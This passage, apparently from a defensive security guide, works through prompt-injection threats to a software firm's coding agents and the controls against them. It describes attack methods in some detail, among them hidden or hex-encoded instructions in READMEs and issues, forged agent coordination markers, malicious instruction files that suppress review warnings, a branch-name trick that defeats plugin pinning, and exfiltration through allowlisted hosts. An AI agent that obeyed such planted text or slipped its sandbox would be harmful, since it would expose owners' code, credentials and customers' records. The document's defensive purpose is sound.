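If Marlow attracted attackers the way Gemini CLI has, the sorter would account for $280,000 of a total of about $316,000. The figures in the other rows would probably rise too, since attackers interested in the firm would not limit themselves to issues.

Two paths from the earlier table, through the sorter's summary and through memory notes, have no row here. Chu's survey of 116 papers found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting from one session to another. Li and colleagues have shown that harmless instructions often get through, but not how often anyone attempts an attack. Marlow should record both paths as unknown, because leaving them out of the sum treats them as zero.

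### Expected loss or worst outcome

The issue sorter is the least urgent of the four paths when ranked by expected loss for an average project, but among the most urgent when ranked by worst outcome, because a malicious release would reach every clinic that uses the library. Marlow has to decide which ranking to follow.

Expected loss helps a business decide which attack paths to fix first. Almost any agent with a developer's access could, at worst, expose the clinics' records, so a ranking by worst outcome would put every laptop path level. That ranking can also justify unlimited spending on an event that may never happen, while a smaller loss recurs every month. Because expected loss is calculated from separate estimates, colleagues can dispute each one and correct it when better evidence arrives.

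The main argument for looking at the worst outcome is that attackers choose targets that offer valuable access. A firm can multiply the frequency of floods by the damage they cause because a building's value does not affect how often it floods. If Marlow gave the sorter a token for the clinics' records, the loss from an attack would rise, and so might the number of attacks. A calculation that changed *L* but not *a* would understate the new risk.

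An attacker who has chosen Marlow will also revise the text and pick the easiest path. The firm can model this by assuming that an attack is under way and that the agent will eventually comply, which leaves only *h* × *L*. The sorter then moves from last place to first, with expected damage of $1 million, compared with $500,000 through either laptop path and $100,000 through the review agent.

Today's attack rate may also be a poor guide to next year's. David C points out that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern. The pattern may not repeat, but the possibility is a reason not to leave a dangerous permission in place just because few people have abused it so far.

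Marlow can use both rankings, one after the other. It should first look for outcomes it could not survive or undo, and remove the permissions that make them possible wherever this would cause little disruption. It can then rank the remaining paths by expected loss. The sorter's ability to run commands makes such an outcome possible and isn't needed to sort issues, so Marlow should remove it. An attacker could still cause a false label or a misleading comment, which might cost $1,000 to fix. Even with four attacks a year and Luna's 41 per cent compliance, the expected loss would fall from $1.65 million to about $1,650. Keeping the command line and switching to a model with 7 per cent compliance would leave the expected loss at $280,000.

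The laptop agents are harder, because developers do need them to run commands. Expected loss is more useful there, since it helps Marlow decide which tasks and sources to limit more tightly.

### How this compares with official guidance

The Australian document is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to model threats before deployment, using current lists of AI risks, and to update their risk models as attackers change their methods. They also advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, which supports Marlow's decision about the sorter.

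On laptops, the guidance is stricter than Marlow's model, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can reach the clinics' records through a developer's cloud login does not meet that standard, even if the expected loss is modest. Marlow could stop using laptop agents, or make their work low-risk by taking away the cloud login. The agencies wrote for governments and critical infrastructure as well as industry, and a small software firm might reasonably accept more risk than a power company. But Marlow stores medical appointment data for other businesses, so it would be accepting some of that risk on its customers' behalf.

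The agencies also suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Marlow's formula has no separate term for reversibility, which is included in *L*. Marlow should add a reversibility column to the path table, because two paths with the same expected loss may call for different treatment if only one can be undone. For example, a maintainer can correct a false label in seconds but can't recall a release that customers have already installed.

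For a deeper analysis, the agencies recommend STPA-Sec, a security version of a method engineers developed to study accidents. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and asks when each control action would be unsafe. At Marlow, approving a pull request is unsafe when the same pull request supplied the reviewer's instructions. The agencies say a component-by-component review can miss this kind of problem, because no single component has failed. STPA-Sec takes longer than STRIDE, so Marlow might use it only for the two automated agents.

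David C, the NCSC's technical director, offers a simpler rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Strangers can comment on Marlow's issues but cannot run commands in its build system, so this rule also removes the sorter's command line. Applied strictly, it removes labelling too, because GitHub does not let strangers label issues in someone else's repository. Marlow would have to make an exception and accept that some labels will be wrong. The rule is even more restrictive on a laptop. Text from a web page stays in the context, so after opening one page the agent should have only a stranger's access for the rest of the session. Few developers would find such an agent useful for long, but the rule shows how far ordinary practice is from what David C considers safe.

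NIST, the American standards agency, has taken a different approach, based on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. Digital Health Insights reports that NIST planned to add overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, including one for single agents, with coding assistants as an example. The overlays are written for companies that already have ordinary security controls. They could help Marlow check whether its controls are suitable, but the firm would still have to work out its own paths and losses.

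OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published one for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces its ten categories. The first is agent goal hijack, in which hidden text redirects an agent. Analysts using STRIDE have to add this threat themselves. The other categories include tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, memory poisoning, and exploitation of people's trust in agents.

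The categories overlap. An attack through Marlow's issue sorter would count as goal hijack, tool misuse and unexpected code execution. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the GitHub MCP attack under supply chain vulnerabilities, although the server worked as intended and the attack began with a stranger's issue. Marlow should therefore not add up separate loss estimates for each category, because it would count the same attack several times.

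The list works better as a check for missing paths. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates the identity category with a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff. An attacker then sends a request to the second agent, which uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. Marlow's table has a path for text passing from the sorter to a laptop agent but none for a credential passing the other way, so Marlow adds this as a seventh path. A laptop agent could paste a token into an issue comment while explaining a fix, and the sorter would then read it, as could anyone else.

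### When to review the model again

The Cloud Security Alliance says that a threat model kept as a document is out of date as soon as someone writes it, and recommends running the analysis automatically in the CI/CD pipeline. Automation can detect a new permission in a workflow file but not a newspaper article about the company, so Marlow also lists the events that require a person to review the model, along with the part of the formula each one changes.

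| Event | What may change |
|---|---|
| A private repository becomes public, or outsiders gain a way to start an agent | Items read and share carrying an attack |
| An agent gets a new MCP server, plugin or other source of text | Items read and share carrying an attack |
| The project becomes well known or starts paying rewards for reported flaws | Share carrying an attack |
| The model or harness changes, including a switch to a cheaper model | Chance the agent complies |
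| An approval step disappears, or another job or agent starts to act on an agent's output | Chance that harm follows |
| An agent gains a tool or token, or shares storage with a more privileged job | Chance that harm follows, and loss |
| The firm starts to hold more sensitive data | Loss |
| Someone attacks the firm, or a researcher publishes an attack on a harness it uses | Any of them |

Some of these changes look too small to mention to a security team. A developer might add a cache to speed up a slow job, or let a second agent read the first one's comments. In the agencies' purchasing example, the organisation checked the agent's permissions only when first deploying it, and other agents later came to depend on it. Marlow asks developers to name the affected path in any pull request that changes an agent's workflow, which takes a minute and gives the reviewer something specific to check.

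A failed attack should also prompt a review. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their text, so a run of rejected tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. Marlow should not depend on this sign, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the sorter. Marlow also schedules a review of the whole model every six months, since no single event shows when attackers become interested in a project.

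## Controlling which text reaches the agent

Marlow's revised threat model shows where outsiders' text enters its agents' contexts. The firm can block some of that text and give some of the rest less authority. Security advisers often shorten this to "treat repository text as untrusted input", a rule programmers know from databases and web forms. The rule is sound, but the usual way to follow it does not work on a language model.

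### Why text for a model cannot be escaped

A program can escape a customer's name before putting it into a database command. This means rewriting any character with a special meaning, such as a quotation mark, so that the database reads it as part of the name. Escaping works because the database language has a fixed grammar that specifies which characters can end a piece of data and start a command.

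English has no special characters that mark text as an instruction, so a filter has nothing to rewrite in a sentence like "run the setup script first". A model can follow that sentence in quotation marks, in capitals or in French. Encoding the whole sentence fails too, because a model that can decode it can still follow it, and if the model can't decode it, the agent loses a document it may need. Attackers already rely on models to decode text. Nakibly and Babo report that the hidden README text urging agents to buy a cryptocurrency token was a string of hexadecimal digits, which would get past a filter that looks for English phrases.

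Treating text as untrusted therefore means deciding, for each source, whether the agent needs the text and who must approve it before it loads. Any text the agent does load may still influence what the model does.

### Removing hidden text

The simplest filter deletes the text GitHub does not display, so that the agent and the maintainer read the same document. It needs no model, and Nakibly and Babo's detector processed about 4,300 items a second on one laptop-class machine. When they replayed the attacks they had collected with the HTML comments removed, none of the five models carried out an attack.

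A careless filter damages ordinary text. GitHub displays comment markup inside a code block, so a filter that deletes it there would corrupt code examples. Invisible Unicode characters also have legitimate uses in emoji and in Persian and Arabic spelling. Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 passages of invisible Unicode in two million READMEs and found only one instruction for an agent reading the file. A filter can leave ordinary uses alone and still flag long runs of invisible characters, which attackers might use if comments stopped working.

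The filter does nothing about instructions in plain view, such as the setup notes in the 0DIN demonstration. It also deletes messages that projects rely on. Only 43 of the 2,281 pieces of hidden text in the GitHub census were attacks, so removing all hidden text would delete about 52 other messages for each attack. Some of those messages are safeguards. For example, the OpenHands projects hide an instruction in their pull request template for contributors' agents not to edit a section reserved for humans, so that a person vouches for the testing. Nakibly and Babo found one platform that strips every HTML comment before its agent reads the text, which would remove such safeguards along with the attacks.

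### Messages to a project's own agents

Two thirds of the hidden text (1,519 of the 2,281 pieces) came from projects that were instructing or coordinating their own agents. The number of projects doing this in new issues and pull requests rose from 11 in June 2026 to 69 in September. Some of their agents use hidden markers to claim issues, so a filter that deleted the markers could cause two agents to start on the same issue.

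Leaving the markers in place lets outsiders forge them. A false claim might leave an issue unattended. Forging one of the 47 markers that record approvals or skipped checks could do more damage, because it might get unreviewed code into a product.

The remedy is to verify who posted a marker before acting on it, which is more reliable when a program reads the marker than when a model does. Programs read 533 of the 1,519 markers, including at least 32 of the 47, and a program can check the account against a list every time. A model reads the other 986 as instructions. Telling the model to trust only maintainers' markers adds another instruction that an attacker can try to counter, so the harness should delete markers from unknown accounts before the model receives the thread.

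GitHub labels each author by their relationship to the repository, but it shows an organisation's member as a contributor if their membership is private. Authors with the contributor label wrote 299 of the 1,519 markers (20 per cent), and Nakibly and Babo verified that they were project leads. A check that accepted only owners, members and collaborators would reject all 299. Accepting contributors as well would admit anyone who had ever had a change merged, even a typo fix. A list of named accounts avoids both errors if someone keeps it up to date.

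For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo recommend replacing the hidden marker with a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. Marlow would need a signal that its issue sorter cannot set. The sorter reads strangers' text and can add labels, so a label it could have added does not prove that a maintainer approved anything.

### Filtering by author

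Nakibly and Babo advise filtering hidden text by author rather than by format. The filter deletes text hidden by outsiders and keeps text hidden by the project's own members and bots. The difficulty is that GitHub copies the project's own template text into outsiders' issues. For their census, Nakibly and Babo recognised this text by comparing it with past versions of each repository's templates, accepting close matches as well as exact ones.

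Close matching is suitable for a census of hidden text, but a filter should keep only text that exactly matches a template comment. Under one of the census's matching rules, hidden text counted as template text if it contained a template comment and was no more than twice as long as that comment. If a filter used this rule, an attacker could copy a template comment and add almost the same amount of their own text.

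A business can also filter by author, refusing to start the agent for outsiders. Of the 43 attacks, 30 came from someone other than the repository's owner. Twenty-nine of these came from accounts with no association with the project, and the account behind the other no longer exists. This filter would have stopped nearly all 30. The remaining 13 attacks came from the owner's account, so the filter would not protect an agent that works in someone else's repository.

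The filter has to check who wrote the text as well as who started the agent. The *GitInject* researchers tested a workflow that started Cline whenever a comment mentioned it and then passed the whole issue to the model. In all five runs, their test issue got the agent, running GPT-4o mini, to list the owner's private repositories in its response. They recommend letting only members and owners start the agent. That would prevent a stranger from carrying out the attack alone, but a member who asked the agent about a stranger's issue would still pass the stranger's text to the model.

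The account that posts a text sometimes belongs to someone who neither wrote the text nor read it carefully. The game bot whose user secretly asked for a million points files its users' requests as GitHub issues, so GitHub records the account the bot posts from, not the user who made the request. Marlow's sorter causes the same problem when it posts summaries.

The filter is no use for the sorter, because the sorter's job is to read strangers' issues. It suits the review agent better, although outside contributors would then have to wait for a person to review their work.

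### Loading instruction files from a reviewed branch

A model can't tell an attacker's instruction file from the owner's, so the workflow has to select the right file before the agent loads it. It can take instruction files from the main branch and ignore the copies on the contributor's branch. The review agent can still receive a proposed change to AGENTS.md as part of the code under review, where it has less authority than a loaded instruction file.

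*GitInject* tested a cruder version, in which the workflow deleted every .md file before the agent started. This stopped all six attacks that used instruction files, but it also removed the README and other documentation, which a reviewer may need to check. Using the main branch's copies should stop the same attacks without removing the documentation. However, if a contributor reorganises the project and updates its guidance, the agent would review the change under the old guidance.

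Some alternatives are weaker. Rejecting every pull request that changes CLAUDE.md, the agent's instruction file, also rejects legitimate improvements to it. Filtering pull requests by which files they change is easy to defeat, because an attacker can include a small code change in the same pull request as the instruction file.

The researchers tested only Markdown, but harnesses also use other formats. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from plain-text TOML files, and Anthropic's GitHub workflow supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. A filter for .md files would not remove either. Vendors decide which files carry authority, and the list grew during the study, so a business has to recheck it whenever it upgrades a harness.

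Git settings are another gap. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws that could let a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no patch when the article appeared. All eight involve hostile settings rather than injected text, but the settings arrive in the same folder as the text, and a Markdown filter would not remove them.

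### Reviewing instruction files as code

Loading files from the main branch helps only if someone reviewed them before they got there. A change to AGENTS.md should need the same approval as a change to the login code. The rule should also cover skills, hooks, agent settings and any README that an instruction file imports.

Reviewers need to see the raw text, including any invisible characters. *GitInject* cites a 2025 demonstration by Karliner, who used such characters to hide instructions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot rule files from human reviewers.

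Malicious instructions can look reasonable even when a reviewer can see them. In the *GitInject* attack that suppressed a security warning, the instruction file contained an instruction to leave certain comparisons alone because a separate security team reviewed those modules. That could be true at a large company. For each line, a reviewer should ask what the agent would start or stop doing because of it, and whether the stated reason is correct.

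Automated scanners are a limited substitute because traditional ones often miss instructions written as prose, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). Trent also reports that the security company Snyk found critical issues, which include exposed secrets as well as malware, in about 13.4 per cent of the publicly available skills it examined. A later analysis, also cited by Trent, confirmed 157 of nearly 100,000 skills as malicious, or roughly one in 600. The second figure is the better guide to how often a business would install a malicious skill, though it leaves out any that the analysis missed.

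Repository review also misses files that never pass through a pull request. Trent describes malware that adds a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings on a developer's machine. The hook is stored outside the infected package, so it can remain after the developer removes the package. Repository review would also have missed the AGENTS.md that Forever Security found in a Downloads folder.

### Marking and screening what remains

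When an agent has to read untrusted text, a harness can put each untrusted passage between delimiters and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. Nakibly and Babo did this for their own classifiers, which had to read attackers' text. They also removed any imitation delimiters from the text, so that an attacker could not make the passage appear to end early.

This marking is about as close as a prompt can get to escaping. It protects the delimiters, but the model still reads the words between them, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always got past a marking defence. Marking takes little effort and disrupts little, so a business may as well use it against attackers who do not revise their text, but it does not justify giving the agent more permissions.

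A business can also have a classifier read each item first and hold back anything suspicious. In the census, the stronger model raised only 987 false alarms across 142.7 million items, although these made up nearly all the items it labelled as attacks. At that rate, Marlow's 20,000 items a year would produce about one false alarm every seven years, provided the firm first excluded its own template text. A project that uses hidden markers would see more, since 101 of the false alarms were coordination markers with a commanding tone.

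Missed attacks are the bigger problem. The stronger model gave 11 of the 43 known attacks a milder label, so a filter that blocked only text labeled as an attack would have let those 11 through. Some attackers also try to evade filters. One filed the same request twice in the same project, the second time with disguised characters.

A person needs to review blocked items. Reports of prompt injection flaws often quote an attack, and a classifier that silently discarded such a report would hide a problem the business needs to know about.

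### Results in live workflows

*GitInject* tested several of these controls in live GitHub workflows, along with limits on credentials and tools. All nine of its attacks arrived by pull request. Six used instruction files and three used the pull request's description, one of them to waste the owner's money. The five benign tasks were ordinary review jobs, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing that documentation no longer matched the code. *GitInject* ran each attack and task five times.

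| Countermeasure | Benign tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Do not store the GitHub token when copying the repository | 5 | 6 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, wasted spending |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four manipulated reviews, wasted spending |
| Strip .md files | 4 | 3 | Both attacks in the description, wasted spending |
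| Filter by author | 4 | 0 | None of the nine |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | All nine, though the agent could not merge anything |
| Recommended combination: no stored token, restricted tools, no .md files | 4 | 2 | One manipulated review through the description, wasted spending |
| Recommended combination plus author filter | 3 | 0 | None of the nine |

All nine attacks worked without a defence, so the table shows which attacks each control can block when the model follows the attacker's instructions. It does not show how often an attack would succeed against a newer model.

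A business can't rely on permissions alone to prevent manipulated reviews, because the attacker only needs the agent not to mention a flaw, which requires no tool or token. Of the single controls, only stripping the files and filtering by author reduced the number of manipulated reviews.

The author filter scored perfectly partly because all nine attacks came from outside the trusted list. It would not block a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had merged earlier. The filter lost one benign task in five here, but a project that gets most of its code from outsiders would lose automated review for most of its pull requests.

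The researchers recommend the three-part combination for a fully automated reviewer that accepts outside contributions. Restricting tools and stripping .md files each caused one benign task to fail, and the combination also caused only one failure, so both measures probably broke the same task. Marlow could start with the combination, but use the main branch's copies of .md files instead of deleting them, and test whether the documentation checks work again.

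The combination does not eliminate wasted spending, because even a refusal costs money. GitHub accepts pull request descriptions of up to 65,536 characters. At that length, a run on Claude Opus 4.7 cost the owner $1.11 when the model did the extra work and $0.32 when it refused. The business could limit this spending by rejecting very long descriptions before the model starts, but it would have to write that check itself and would turn away some large, legitimate pull requests.

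### When the reviewed version is not the one that loads

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, and a careful marketplace reviews each plugin before offering it. It also pins the plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code, to stop the author from changing the plugin after the review. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw that defeated pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it.

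*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how this happens. Git allows almost any branch name, including one identical to the commit hash that identifies a snapshot of the code. If a name matches both a branch and a snapshot, Git uses the branch. Someone who controls a plugin's repository can therefore name a branch after the approved snapshot's hash and put different code in it. The agent installs that code and reports that it successfully installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same problem with a different branch name.

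An attacker first needs control of a plugin's repository. This is an obstacle, but AIR says its earlier research found 925 skills already in use whose repositories outsiders could take over, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, so it benefits from distrust of the alternatives. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin that was harmless when installed could later become malicious without the victim doing anything.

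The fix is a single check after the download that stops the installation unless the code matches the pin. Anthropic added it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Constantin reported that, as of 21 September, Microsoft had not shipped a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem itself, because the agent interprets the pin. It could accept plugins only from services that forbid branch names that look like hashes, but according to AIR that would limit it to little more than GitHub, and it would not help with Gemini CLI.

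A business should therefore update the agent itself and turn off automatic plugin updates wherever the agent does not verify what it loads. Turning them off delays genuine fixes, so someone has to review and install those by hand.

The check matters more as businesses route more through plugins. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that GitHub now lets administrators require Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers to come from plugins. That gives a security team one place to review them, but the review does little good if the agent can load something the team didn't review.

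Marlow can apply the same check to instruction files. Before the review agent starts, the workflow can compute a fingerprint of every instruction file the harness is about to load and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version on the main branch. The override file that Li and colleagues used against Codex would fail this check because it has no approved version.

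## Auditing and limiting what the agent can reach

Some hostile text will get past any filter, so Marlow also has to work out what its agents could do after reading it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests finding the most serious effect that an agent can complete before it needs another independent decision. Marlow can audit each agent's access to identify that effect, then set limits to reduce it.

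### The audit, step by step

1. List every agent, including those that developers installed themselves.
2. Record who or what can start it.
3. Record the identity it uses, which may be its own account or a developer's login.
4. List its tokens, with what each one permits and when it expires.
5. List the secrets in its environment, including credential files and saved logins.
6. List its connectors, and what each can read and change.
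7. List its network routes and any storage it shares with other jobs.
8. Suppose the agent followed every instruction it read. Write down the worst it could do and whether anyone could undo it.

The first step is difficult because a developer can install an agent without asking anyone. Endor Labs' *Prompt Injection Against Coding Agents* (2026) advises including agents and connectors that nobody approved. Marlow can search its repositories for workflows that start an agent, and search its laptops for the settings folders that harnesses create. A personal subscription may appear only in an expense claim.

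For the second step, the auditor needs to check the platform's defaults as well as the workflow file. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository do not start the agent unless the owner allows it, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Marlow's setup has no such default for issues, so any stranger can start the sorter.

The fifth step covers everything in the environment, whether or not the agent needs it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent writes can use any files, credentials and network access available where it runs. The auditor should also test the answers. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run a few test commands to confirm that the sandbox works, because commands a developer types usually run outside the sandbox.

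The last step looks at the whole list together, because connectors that seem harmless alone can be dangerous in combination.

### A sample record for the issue sorter

*GitInject* tested a workflow that resembles Marlow's sorter and was built on Anthropic's GitHub tool. Any outsider could start that workflow, the job stored its GitHub credentials on the machine, and the agent had no restrictions on its tools. The table shows Marlow's audit record before and after correction.

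| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Nobody named | The library's lead maintainer |
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue or comments | Anyone who opens an issue, up to 150 runs a day |
| Identity | An account shared with other build jobs | One identity for reading and another for writing |
| Tokens | One token that reads the repository and writes to issues | A read-only token for the reading job; an issue-writing token for the writing job; both expire with the job |
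| Secrets | The key that pays for the model | None; a separate proxy adds the key |
| Tools | Labels, comments and any shell command | A form to fill in |
| Connectors | None | None |
| Network and storage | The whole internet; a cache shared with the publishing job | The model only, through the proxy; no shared cache |
| Output | Any label and any comment | One label from a list of eight |
| Worst outcome | An attacker's code in a published release | Wrong labels and 150 wasted runs a day |
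| Can Marlow undo it? | No, once customers have installed the release | Yes, apart from the money spent |

After the correction, the sorter no longer writes summaries, so developers have to read the issues themselves. But a stranger's instructions can no longer reach a laptop agent through a comment posted from Marlow's own account. The list of labels leaves out "confirmed" in case another job ever assigns confirmed issues to a coding agent.

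### What scans of real companies have found

In 2026, two security vendors published data from their customers' systems. Both sell products that address the problems they report, and their customers may not be typical.

Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) draws on second-quarter data from more than 1,200 organisations that use the company's cloud security platform. Of those that had adopted AI, 29.5 per cent kept at least one AI key or other secret in an insecure location. Among users of Anthropic's programming kit, the figure was 40 per cent, up from 13 per cent in Orca's 2024 report. Organisations that used Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, ran an average of about 15 agents with cloud permissions, and 57 per cent had not set up Bedrock's guardrails.

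The findings on exposed keys are the most useful for an access audit. The guardrails include content filters, so the absence of guardrails does not show how much an agent can reach. Many of the Bedrock agents are also probably not coding agents.

Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) draws on more than 3,000 customer accounts and about 1.39 million code repositories. A third of the organisations were building with agents, up from 28 per cent in Snyk's January report. Half of those used both agent frameworks and MCP servers, up from 36 per cent in January. The January sample had about 500 organisations, so the change in sample may explain some of the increase.

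Snyk's data don't fully support its title. In its scans, the full set of AI components in an organisation's code was about three times as large as its list of models. Organisations overlook the rest only if their security teams list only models, and Snyk doesn't report how many do. Repository scans would also miss many agents that developers install on their laptops, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

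### Separate identities and narrow tokens

When an agent uses a developer's login, its actions look like the developer's in the logs, and Marlow can't cut off the agent without locking out the developer. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. It doesn't reduce the agent's access by itself, because an administrator can give the new account all the permissions the developer had.

Agents that work on the same task may also need different permissions. Bouras and colleagues point out that a single policy for the whole task cannot provide this. If one agent runs tests and another edits code, a shared policy has to allow each agent to do both.

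A narrow token limits what an attacker can use. According to GitHub, its agentic workflows can read other repositories only with a personal access token that covers them, so a narrower token would probably have kept private code out of reach in GitLost. But a service may not offer a permission as narrow as the task. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the same permission for adding a label as for posting a comment, so a token that lets Marlow's sorter label issues would also let it post public comments. Marlow has to enforce the narrower limit in the program that holds the token.

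Short-lived tokens help after a theft. Cline's exposed npm token still worked eight days after Adnan Khan published the flaw. A token that expired with its job would have been useless by then. Many businesses leave credentials in place for months. Orca cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 92 per cent failed to replace machine credentials within 90 days. Expiry does not stop an attacker who uses the token while the job is running. OpenAI says that stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid and that revoking a token does not stop work already under way, so an emergency plan needs to both stop the agent and revoke its tokens.

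### Jobs without secrets

An agent cannot leak a credential it cannot read, so some coding tools keep credentials out of its reach. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a setup script installs packages, then removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a proxy that holds the key for the model and forwards the agent's requests. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real credential, and a proxy substitutes the real one only in requests to approved addresses.

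These designs stop an attacker from copying the key, but a hijacked agent can still use it through the proxy. GitHub warns that its proxy does not check which program inside the agent's container sent a request. An attacker who controls the agent could therefore run up the owner's bill without seeing the key.

The setup stage also remains exposed. If Codex's setup script installs a malicious package, the package runs while the secrets are present and the network is open.

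### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a running program can do, regardless of the model's output. It has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that without network limits, an agent could send out a developer's login keys, and without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access.

Default settings vary widely, as the vendors' documentation shows.

| Product | Default limits | Not covered |
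|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop | None until someone turns the sandbox on | File and web tools, MCP servers and hooks, even with the sandbox on |
| Codex on a laptop | Commands can write only to the project and temporary folders, and have no network access | Web search, which uses OpenAI's stored copy of the web |
| Codex in the cloud | A separate container, with no internet access while the agent works | The setup stage |
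| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A firewall that allows GitHub and common package registries | MCP servers and setup steps |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A read-only agent, a firewall and separate writing jobs | Wider access from a token that the owner adds |

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox leaves some gaps. Commands can write only to a few folders, but they can read almost the whole computer, including credential files that nobody has listed as protected. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after the developer or another model checks it.

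An administrator can close some of these gaps by requiring the sandbox, preventing Claude Code from starting without it, and blocking retries outside it. Codex has similar controls. OpenAI documents profiles that make chosen files unreadable, and OpenAI (2026) says its staff must run Codex inside the sandbox, under settings they cannot override.

MCP servers and hooks need a wider boundary. Datadog's attack on Codex used a project's settings to start a hostile MCP server, and Claude Code would run a local server like that with the developer's full access. Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine restricts these programs too. The container should still hold as little as possible, because OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in one without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

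### Outbound network limits

Most network limits use an allowlist, a list of addresses the agent may contact. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks the kind of traffic that most DNS lookups use. If the developer had turned the sandbox on and refused a retry outside it, 0DIN's setup script should therefore have failed to fetch its instructions.

The usual weakness is that attackers can also use an approved address. GitHub says Copilot's default allowlist includes the package registries for JavaScript and most other popular languages. An agent could therefore download a malicious package like the one in the agentjacking attack, although the firewall might stop the package from sending stolen data to an unlisted address. GitHub also says sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

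Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the requested host but by default does not inspect encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let an attacker send data out. Some attackers can also disguise a request for a forbidden host as one for an approved host.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured how blocking network access affects both attacks and legitimate work. They gave an agent small repository tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. In other runs, they planted instructions to steal a secret or change a protected file. With a strict sandbox, they observed no harm from the attacks. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because the sandbox blocked every upload.

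The researchers then added a program outside the sandbox that sent requests to the approved service. The uploads worked again, but some attacks now sent the secret to that service, because the program checked the address but not the contents. A further check blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. It allowed all the harmless uploads, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. The study used one locally run model and tasks that the researchers wrote, so it shows how an allowlist can fail but doesn't measure how often that happens.

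### Splitting reading from writing

A business can let one job read untrusted text and another make changes, as GitHub does in its agentic workflows. The agent runs with read-only permissions and can only propose changes, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* sorts into named types, such as creating an issue. After the agent finishes, separate programs check the proposals before a job with write permission carries them out.

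The owner chooses which types to allow and how many of each, for example no more than three pull requests per run. The checks can also remove web addresses and known secrets. A second model, without write access, looks for leaks and malicious code. An attacker may be able to mislead this model too, since it reads material the first agent produced.

*GH-AWTrace* (2026) contains 25,014 GitHub agentic workflows from 5,051 repositories, so many projects already use this system. Most of their owners may not have thought about injection. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) found in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* that only 9.4 per cent of the workflows they labelled explicitly addressed it, while more than 93 per cent specified outputs and constraints. Workflows that do not mention injection still get the platform's default limits, so the omission matters most where someone has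 loosened those limits.

Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* warns that the split does not make an overly broad token harmless. In GitLost, the private code leaked through a comment, a permitted type of output that can contain almost anything the agent has read.

Marlow therefore gives its writing job a stricter rule. The reading job returns a number from one to eight, and the writing job adds the matching label or raises an error if it receives anything else. One choice from eight carries three bits of information, so even if the reading job had a 160-bit key, an attacker would need at least 54 issues to leak it through the labels.

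Fixed formats are harder to use for reports and other prose. Singh and Srinivasa tried allowing only uploads that exactly matched an approved text. This stopped both attack runs but also rejected both harmless reports, which differed only in formatting. A version that ignored those differences accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks, but they ran it only four times. Both versions require the business to know in advance what the report should contain.

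### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea of the lethal trifecta into a rule for designing agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside

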